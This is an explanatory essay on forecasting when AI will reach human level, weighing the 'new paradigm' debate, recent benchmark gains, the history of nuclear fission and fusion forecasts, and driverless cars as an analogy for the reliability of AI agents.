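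Developers now also train language models on practice tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs, rewarding successful attempts. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. Narayanan and Kapoor had said a similar technique might work for code, but expected such cases to be exceptions. Their statement about scaling alone may still be true, since developers did not rely on it, but it was a poor guide to how far language models would get.

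Yann LeCun, who in 2017 defended neural networks against the charge of alchemy, doubts that large language models (LLMs) are the right kind of neural network. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets it predict the results of its actions. His approach trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A robot running one such system, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had not seen before. In 2026 his new company, AMI Labs, raised more than a billion dollars to develop the idea.

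The evidence on whether language models can form world models is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that it had formed an internal picture of the board. In a later experiment, a network learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York City, but its internal map contained impossible streets.

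LeCun can also point to how much experience machines need. The Transformer article's writer passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so the difference applies to deep learning more widely. Needing so much practice is a real weakness, but nobody has shown that it is permanent.

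### How long would a new method take?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%. Even someone sure that it needs one has to estimate how long that idea will take to find. Scott Alexander attempts such an estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the latest big advance happened *a* years ago, the rule gives the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next one as:

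*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. Setting the formula to 75% gives *t* = *a*/3, which means a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as deep learning within about five years. He notes that enthusiasts who expect AGI from language models alone name similar dates.

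The same formula also gives the long waits, which Alexander leaves out:

| Size of the advance needed | Previous one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| As big as networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

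The estimates depend mostly on which row one believes. Alexander does not consider the bottom row because he thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does. Brooks's rockets, which rely on different principles and equations, seem to belong in that row or even further down. The formula can't settle this disagreement. It extrapolates from a single interval each time and assumes that one advance will be enough. Alexander expects faster progress than it implies because the number of AI researchers has grown so much. Still, his argument succeeds against anyone who concludes that AI is far away just because it needs a new method.

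He also argues that a new method would start where the old one stopped. As long as bigger language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If that improvement stopped, the companies would try the alternatives they already had, and he expects that progress would resume after only a few months of confusion.

Aircraft engines offer Alexander some support. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which limits how fast a propeller aircraft can fly. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, and a German jet flew in 1939, while propeller fighters were still improving. By 1945 a jet held the official speed record. The history of AI offers less support. Neural networks already existed when hand-written rules ran into trouble, but they took decades rather than months to replace them. Alexander could reply that neural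 networks first needed fast computers, which companies now have.

Another reply to the sceptics is that progress may not need a single big idea comparable to the rocket. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, programmers cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 changes. Each change made training only about 14% faster on average, but 21 such gains multiply to a factor of about 15.

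As a sceptic can point out, no number of small improvements to horses produced a car. But early cars were only slightly better than horses, so transport improved fairly smoothly even though the design changed completely. Steady gains in what AI can do are therefore compatible with a change of method, and they can't prove that the present method will be enough. The contest improved the speed of reaching a fixed goal, which gives no evidence about abilities that no language model has yet shown.

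### Two tests with rapid gains

If language models have met a barrier, it should show up as an ability that hardly improves. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs tests to find such abilities. Its first test, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), making language models bigger barely helped with these puzzles. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3 systems, which reason at length before answering. Making models bigger had therefore met something like a barrier, but developers got past it by adding extended reasoning to language models rather than abandoning them.

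*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made up of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how few actions a system uses compared with people, so trying moves at random lowers it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI system scored 0.50% in March 2026.

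In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's score came from a different harness, with which it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting turned off. Astra's best result under standard conditions was 62.7%, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

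To create FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI asked mathematicians for problems as hard as a small research project, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology site QbitAI reported, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

The scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. It had addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so the corrections can explain only part of the rise from 5%.

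These results are evidence against some of the proposed barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, which ARC-AGI-3 tests with games that its designers chose because AI found them hard. Anyone who expected language models to keep scoring near zero on it was wrong within six months.

A different barrier could still exist. The games in ARC-AGI-3 take most people a few minutes, and the score counts only moves, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The games don't test whether a system can work dependably for weeks. FrontierMath supplies well-defined problems, while a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

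Training may also have made the tests easier for the models. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had, intentionally or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours without being given it. The foundation keeps the scoring games for ARC-AGI-3 private and tries to make each one new, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The results make it less likely that the present method is close to its limit, but they can't show how far it will go.

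### When is a change a new method?

Developers have added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and the use of tools to language models. Whether these additions count as new methods depends on what one means by a method:

| Change | Does it alter the network's design? | Does it alter what the network learns from? | Does it alter how the system works on a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | Yes | Not by itself |
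| Long reasoning before an answer | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Tools and stored notes | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| LeCun's V-JEPA 2 | Partly; it also uses transformers | Yes | Yes |

*ARC-AGI-3* treats reasoning models as a new paradigm, and Alexander lists long reasoning among the landmark discoveries. Someone who considers only the network's design would say the method has hardly changed since 2017. Changes to the software around a model can also make a large difference, though few people would compare them to replacing a ladder with a rocket. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

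ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact symbolic notation. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, argues that language models need to be combined with symbolic procedures, and he co-founded a company to do this. He could cite Astra's notation as support. An enthusiast could reply that Astra is a language model that learned to use symbols without a separate symbolic system. The two could agree on everything Astra did but disagree about whether its method was new.

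This makes it easy to protect the Moon analogy from any result. If language models stop improving, a sceptic can say that they were aeroplanes all along, and if one reaches human level with some addition, the sceptic can say that the addition was the rocket. Enthusiasts can protect their position too, by counting every successful addition as more scaling. Brooks warned in 2017 that arguments about a future technology "can never be refuted" when its properties are unknown. He was criticising people who expect AI to have unlimited powers, but the warning applies equally to sceptics who appeal to a rocket that nobody has described.

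To make the analogy testable, a sceptic would have to say in advance which part of present AI must be abandoned and what systems will be unable to do until then. For example, the sceptic could claim that no system built around a network trained mainly to predict text will learn to drive safely from 50 hours of practice, whatever tools or further training developers add. If one did, the sceptic could not call the extra training a rocket, because the claim already allowed for it.

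## Nuclear energy and other inventions that experts ruled out

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. Some people who expect AI will soon match humans tell this story as a warning against experts who say that something can't happen.

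### What Rutherford ruled out

Newspapers reported Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power differently. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a *New York Times* version in which he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The London *Times* left out this limit, but its report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011), has him discussing what one could expect from "these processes". A cable in a New Zealand newspaper, Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford probably meant the narrower claim, about a particular method.

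The method came from Rutherford's own laboratory. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more energy than the proton carried, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the machine uses 100 trillion for every 17 million released, about six million times too much. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Rutherford was right about this method, and no power station today works by firing protons at lithium.

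Rutherford was less sure about neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in his laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce enough of them using little energy. Around 1930 he had also told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

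The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon he foresaw. The conversation with Hankey fits this theory. A letter Rutherford wrote to a friend in 1922 fits it less well, though that was ten years before the discovery of the neutron. He told the friend not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened on Earth long ago. French scientists discovered in 1972 that it had happened, in uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, which sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago.

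### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that he read it "the very next day" and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The timing is uncertain because Szilard told the story in two ways, as the historian Lisa Jardine points out in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*. In one version the idea came to him at once, on 12 September, and in the other it came in early October, after weeks of thought. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard had a heavy cold, but calls this surmise. The cold also kept him from the speech, so Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* is probably wrong to say that he had just attended it.

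Szilard's idea was that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Nobody would then need to aim a new particle at every nucleus. But he didn't know of any such element, and parts of the patent he filed for in 1934 relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. He had hopes for beryllium and later for indium, but neither worked.

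By the end of 1938, the historian Spencer Weart notes, Szilard alone had concentrated on these problems for over five years. In the last days of December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, and asked it to withdraw the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. When Szilard learned of this in January 1939, he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

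Each fission of uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so a chain reaction keeps going if at least 40% of them cause another fission. If two neutrons from each fission cause another, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and a reaction started by a single neutron splits roughly a kilogram of uranium after about 80 doublings. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team spent years finding pure enough materials and arranging them so that few neutrons were lost. On 2 December 1942 their pile of uranium and graphite sustained a chain reaction.

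Szilard had only half of the answer, and he was close to giving up when other people discovered the rest by accident. The story is misleading when told as an overnight refutation, because it suggests that Rutherford missed something a clever outsider could see at once.

### What the story shows about AI

After telling this story, Hendrycks and his co-authors write that AI is "at a similar stage" today. They want governments to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the possibility that AI could become very powerful may be enough to justify that. But the comparison is too vague to serve as a forecast, because "a similar stage" could mean 1933 or 1939. In 1933 nobody knew of a reaction that could work. By the spring of 1939 physicists had measured the neutrons from fission and knew roughly what a reactor would require. Anyone who places AI at the 1939 stage would need comparable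 evidence that a known process is sufficient for human-level AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) responds to people who want to postpone work on the dangers of AGI until it is closer. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reacted only 10% of the time.

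Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal for AGI. According to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists closest to them. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for certainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

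The history of nuclear energy offers good examples of mistaken forecasts. In January 1936 the physicist Niels Bohr said that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The first reactor started less than seven years later. In January 1939, the month in which news of fission spread, a US government report called atomic energy possible but "unattainable practically". People who believed in the technology could also misjudge its timing. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to release atomic energy eventually, but only after they had travelled to the Moon.

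These examples support the claim that a technology can look distant when it is near. They don't show that a technology that looks distant is probably near, because many others looked just as distant and really were distant. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong explained the difference with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that produces the 1. That forecast is reasonable, but it would be a mistake to rule out an early 1, since the chance of rolling one within the next five rolls is about 23%.

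Enrico Fermi's forecast allowed for a nuclear chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts a conversation in early 1939 in which the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions on Szilard's behalf. Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people might die of it. The estimate may well have been reasonable at the time, and Fermi spent the next few years trying to produce a chain reaction.

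A reader on MetaFilter objected to the essay that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the reader had been alive. Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting, disputes the essay's point about alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few of them risk embarrassment.

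Physicists' reaction to fission partly supports both of them. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about fission in a newspaper during a haircut and ran out before the barber had finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, but changed his mind within hours, after seeing the experiment. Physicists responded quickly to clear evidence, as Grace would expect. Yet Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally expected the next generation to build a nuclear weapon, if anyone did, although the United States tested one six and a half years later.

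### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two mistakes that sceptics make about technology. A failure of nerve means having the relevant facts but refusing to accept what follows from them. A failure of imagination means not allowing for a crucial fact that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke attributed Rutherford's mistake to a failure of imagination.

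Several of his examples of failed nerve concern space flight. In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Rutherford in New Zealand, argued that a rocket could never reach the Moon. A gram of anything needs about 15,000 calories to escape Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so he concluded that the explosive couldn't lift itself. But a rocket leaves most of its fuel behind as exhaust. If the exhaust carried all of nitroglycerine's energy, it would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, 24 grams at launch would then be enough for one gram to escape, ignoring practical losses.

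In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton.

Anyone who knew the rocket equation could have corrected Bickerton in 1926, but checking Rutherford's figures in 1933 would only have confirmed them. A critic therefore has to supply a calculation to accuse someone of failed nerve, but can allege failed imagination without evidence, even against people who rightly reject perpetual-motion machines. An enthusiast who says only that AI sceptics lack imagination has given no reason to think they are wrong.

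### Why lists of failed sceptics prove little

Clarke picked sceptics who turned out to be wrong, so his list has a selection effect, as do the lists that include Simon Newcomb's doubts about flight. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in one world sceptics are right nine times out of ten, and in another they are right only half the time:

| | Sceptics right 9 times in 10 | Sceptics right half the time |
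|---|---|---|
| Inventions they rule out | 100 | 20 |
| Inventions that never work | 90 | 10 |
| Inventions that work | 10 | 10 |
| Famous failures on the list | 10 | 10 |

Both lists have the same length and contain only sceptics who were wrong, so a reader can't tell which world a list comes from. A list can mislead even if it includes some sceptics who were right. Suppose that in the first world, where 10% of dismissals were wrong, people remember 90% of the wrong dismissals and 1% of the right ones. About 91% of the dismissals they remember will be wrong.

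To measure how reliable sceptics are, a researcher would have to collect their predictions before the outcomes were known. A list of failed predictions still shows that an expert's dismissal is not proof that an invention won't work. Even in the scenario where sceptics do well, an invention they rule out has a 10% chance of working, the same probability Fermi gave the chain reaction.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argue that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago, so claims of impossibility deserve little trust. They also warn that sceptics have weak grounds for using the past to predict AI's future, but their own argument relies on the past too, so the warning also applies to it.

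### Nuclear promises that failed

A sceptic can use the history of nuclear physics to argue the opposite, because it also includes many failed promises. In 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that electricity would become too cheap to meter. People disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion, which joins light nuclei. Strauss had heard a more cautious estimate in January 1939, when Szilard told him that fission might make bombs possible but probably would not be a cost-effective source of power.

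Nuclear power stations work and now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but Strauss's forecast that this electricity would be too cheap to meter was wrong. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice the original estimate.

Forecasts of capability also failed for fusion. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1958 Cockcroft, who had helped split lithium in 1932, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion by heating its fuel. The researchers withdrew the claim within months. In 1976 US government planners gave dates from 1990 to 2005 for a demonstration plant, depending on the budget, and warned that with too little money there might never be one.

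No fusion plant supplies a grid yet. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and it has reported larger gains since. But its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, so by Rutherford's way of counting, the shot still lost energy. In 2024 ITER, an international fusion project in France, postponed its main experiments with fusion fuel to 2039.

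Defenders of fusion research can fairly say that the 1976 dates depended on funding it never received. Missed forecasts about AI would be harder to excuse this way, since Hendrycks and his co-authors report that investment in training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade.

Fission power came first, even though scientists already had a working example of fusion in the stars. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had suggested by 1920 that fusion powers the stars, and engineers are still trying to build a fusion power plant. They built a fission reactor within four years of the discovery of fission, thirty years before anyone knew of a natural one. Fission was easier to harness because it worked in a stack of uranium and graphite at ordinary temperatures, while most fusion designs need fuel at more than 100 million degrees. Knowing what a technology requires is therefore much more useful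 for forecasting than knowing that it is possible or that experts have dismissed it.

### Does a forecast of 0.4% heed the warning?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) try to spell out what AGI would take. Ari Allyn-Feuer has been a sceptic who turned out to be right, the kind that lists of experts' mistaken predictions leave out. By his own account, he wrote in 2013 that the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through near-vacuum tubes on cushions of air, would not work as designed, and the companies involved later abandoned the design. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, so neither author was hostile to AI.

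They estimate the chance of ten steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
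| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten figures gives a 0.4% chance of AGI. The contest they entered defined AGI as something that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they took this to include large-scale use. An expensive machine that outperformed people at everything would not count. They gave the necessary algorithms a 60% chance, so someone who cites the paper against the possibility of human-level AI by 2043 has misread it.

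The authors admit that a method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every step had an 80% chance, the result would be only 11%. They answer that the steps are all necessary and that they allowed for one success making another more likely.

Their lowest figure, the 16% for running costs, starts from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Ajeya Cotra assumed about 10¹⁵ in her forecast, at least 100,000 times less. They do allow for an AI that needs far less computation than the brain. But even if the cost were certain to fall far enough, the other nine steps would put the chance at only 2.5%.

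A bigger problem is that the 0.4% estimate assumes the list of steps is right. The paper calls it "prudent to avoid high confidence in any scenario" when predicting uninvented technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list is badly wrong, for example because AI could speed up chip-making and robotics far more than the paper forecasts. Suppose also that AGI would then have a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, within the range of 10% to 45% that the contest's judges gave. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%.

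Staying below 1% on these assumptions requires about 97% confidence that the paper's list is sound. That is a lot for a list of steps towards something nobody has built, and the paper's title leaves too little room for the possibility that the list misses something. An estimate of 2% or 3% would still have been far more sceptical than the judges' and would have followed the paper's own advice better.

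## Driverless cars: from demonstration to dependable use

In October 2005 five vehicles drove themselves more than a hundred miles across the Mojave Desert. The public could not hail a driverless car until fifteen years later, and in late 2026 most people still can't. Some AI researchers expect a similar wait for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They argue that an impressive demonstration can precede dependable use by many years, even when the technology looks almost ready. They generally accept that dependable agents are possible, and their argument is about when those agents will arrive.

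### The desert races and the promises

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its first race for driverless vehicles on 13 March 2004, over 142 miles of desert. Nobody won the million-dollar prize. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles. In the second race, on 8 October 2005, five vehicles completed a course of 132 miles, and the one from Stanford University won in just under seven hours. For the third, on 3 November 2007, DARPA used the streets of a disused air base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the eleven finalists finished.

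This progress was faster than some experts expected. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to reduce to rules a computer could follow. Driverless cars made such turns in the 2007 race. Google hired several leading engineers from these races and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

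Then came a run of promises that erred in the other direction:

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience driverless cars | 2017 | Partly kept; selected families in Phoenix rode from April 2017, with a safety driver |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ford will have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Missed |
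| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis will operate at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

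People remember most of these promises because they failed, so the table is biased toward failures. The speakers also had cars or shares to sell. Still, they knew the technology well, and some missed by many years. Brin, who did not say how many cars there would be, came closest. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three years after his deadline, whereas no company has come close to a million robotaxis.

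### Withdrawals and growth

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was supposed to supply the technology for Ford's promised driverless cars.

General Motors kept its subsidiary Cruise running for longer. In October 2023 a car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

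Waymo continued operating and grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It operates in 15 American cities. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state regulator data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

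CleanTechnica's *$16 Billion for Waymo to Dominate the Robotaxi Market in the West* (2026) quotes Waymo's own claim that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. The regulator counts any contact, however minor. It recorded 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which it has published such data.

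In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Kelety that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles nonetheless called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", because similar incidents had happened in May. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, but its cars still drive on city streets.

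The Alphabet division that contains Waymo also loses money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, puts the division's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $372 million and its operating loss at $2.05 billion. The division includes other ventures, so we can't tell how much of the loss is Waymo's. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

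Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on what counts as arrival. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announces that "the age of autonomous mobility at scale has arrived". Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, would disagree, because he considers the job finished only when people no longer need to get a driving licence.

As with flight, the length of the wait also depends on when one starts counting. A truck at Carnegie Mellon drove itself on roads in 1986, 34 years before the Phoenix service opened. The desert race of 2005 took place 15 years before the opening. Karpathy recalls a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, only about six years before it. By his definition of the end, the wait since 1986 has already lasted forty years. "As long as driverless cars took" is therefore of little use as a forecast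 until the forecaster specifies which demonstration and which service they mean.

### Sutskever's Tesla and Karpathy's nines

In March 2023, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, how long AGI would take. Sutskever was reluctant to give a number because, he said, optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He suspected that language models might be in a similar position to his Tesla, which looked as though it could do everything but clearly had a long way to go in reliability. Asked what would explain it if the models had a disappointing effect on the economy, he again named reliability, because people would have to double-check every answer. He thought this outcome unlikely, though. His comparison implies that more work is needed, but not how many years it will take.

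Karpathy gave a fuller version to Patel in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its "first nine". A product needs 99%, 99.9% and so on, and Karpathy thinks each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He called this a "march of nines". He thought the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more to go. He said the experience had left him extremely unimpressed by demonstrations of anything.

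He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure can do serious harm, as in driving. He argued that this also applies to serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. It doesn't apply to casual programming, where a bug does little harm. In the same interview he pointed out that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex had not existed a year or so earlier, and he expected huge demand for them. So even the analogy's best-known advocate describes some AI products as having reached users quickly.

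### What happens over a hundred steps

Simple arithmetic shows why reliability matters so much for agents. Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, that errors are independent of each other, and that nobody repairs them. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then:

*p*ⁿ

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
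| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail most hundred-step tasks. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete about 90% of them.

The table can also be read more hopefully. Each extra nine lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. If each nine takes the same amount of work, steady work produces exponential growth in the length of the tasks an agent can do. Karpathy uses the march of nines to argue for patience, but how much patience is warranted depends on how long each nine takes. By his account, each took roughly two years at Tesla, but the arithmetic doesn't imply that it must take as long for software.

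The amount of testing needed to prove reliability, however, grows with each nine. If a system has had no failures in *N* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*, so proving each further nine takes ten times as many trials. This is slow for cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer people per mile than American drivers do. Developers can test software faster by running many trials at once on rented computers, provided they can detect failures automatically.

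### Why checking breaks the formula

The formula assumes that an error at any step ruins the whole task, but people can often fix their errors. A programmer finds most mistakes when the program crashes or a test fails, and then corrects them. An agent that can run its own code can do the same. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and checking corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its reliability per step rises to 99.9%. That adds a nine even though the agent's first attempts are no better, and it raises the chance of getting through a hundred steps from 37% to 90%.

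Errors may not be independent either. If an agent can fail only by misunderstanding the task at the outset, and it does so 1% of the time, its chance of success is 99% however many steps follow. But checking can be less useful when errors share a cause. An agent that has misread its instructions may write a test that contains the same misreading, and the test will pass. Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, also can't be undone.

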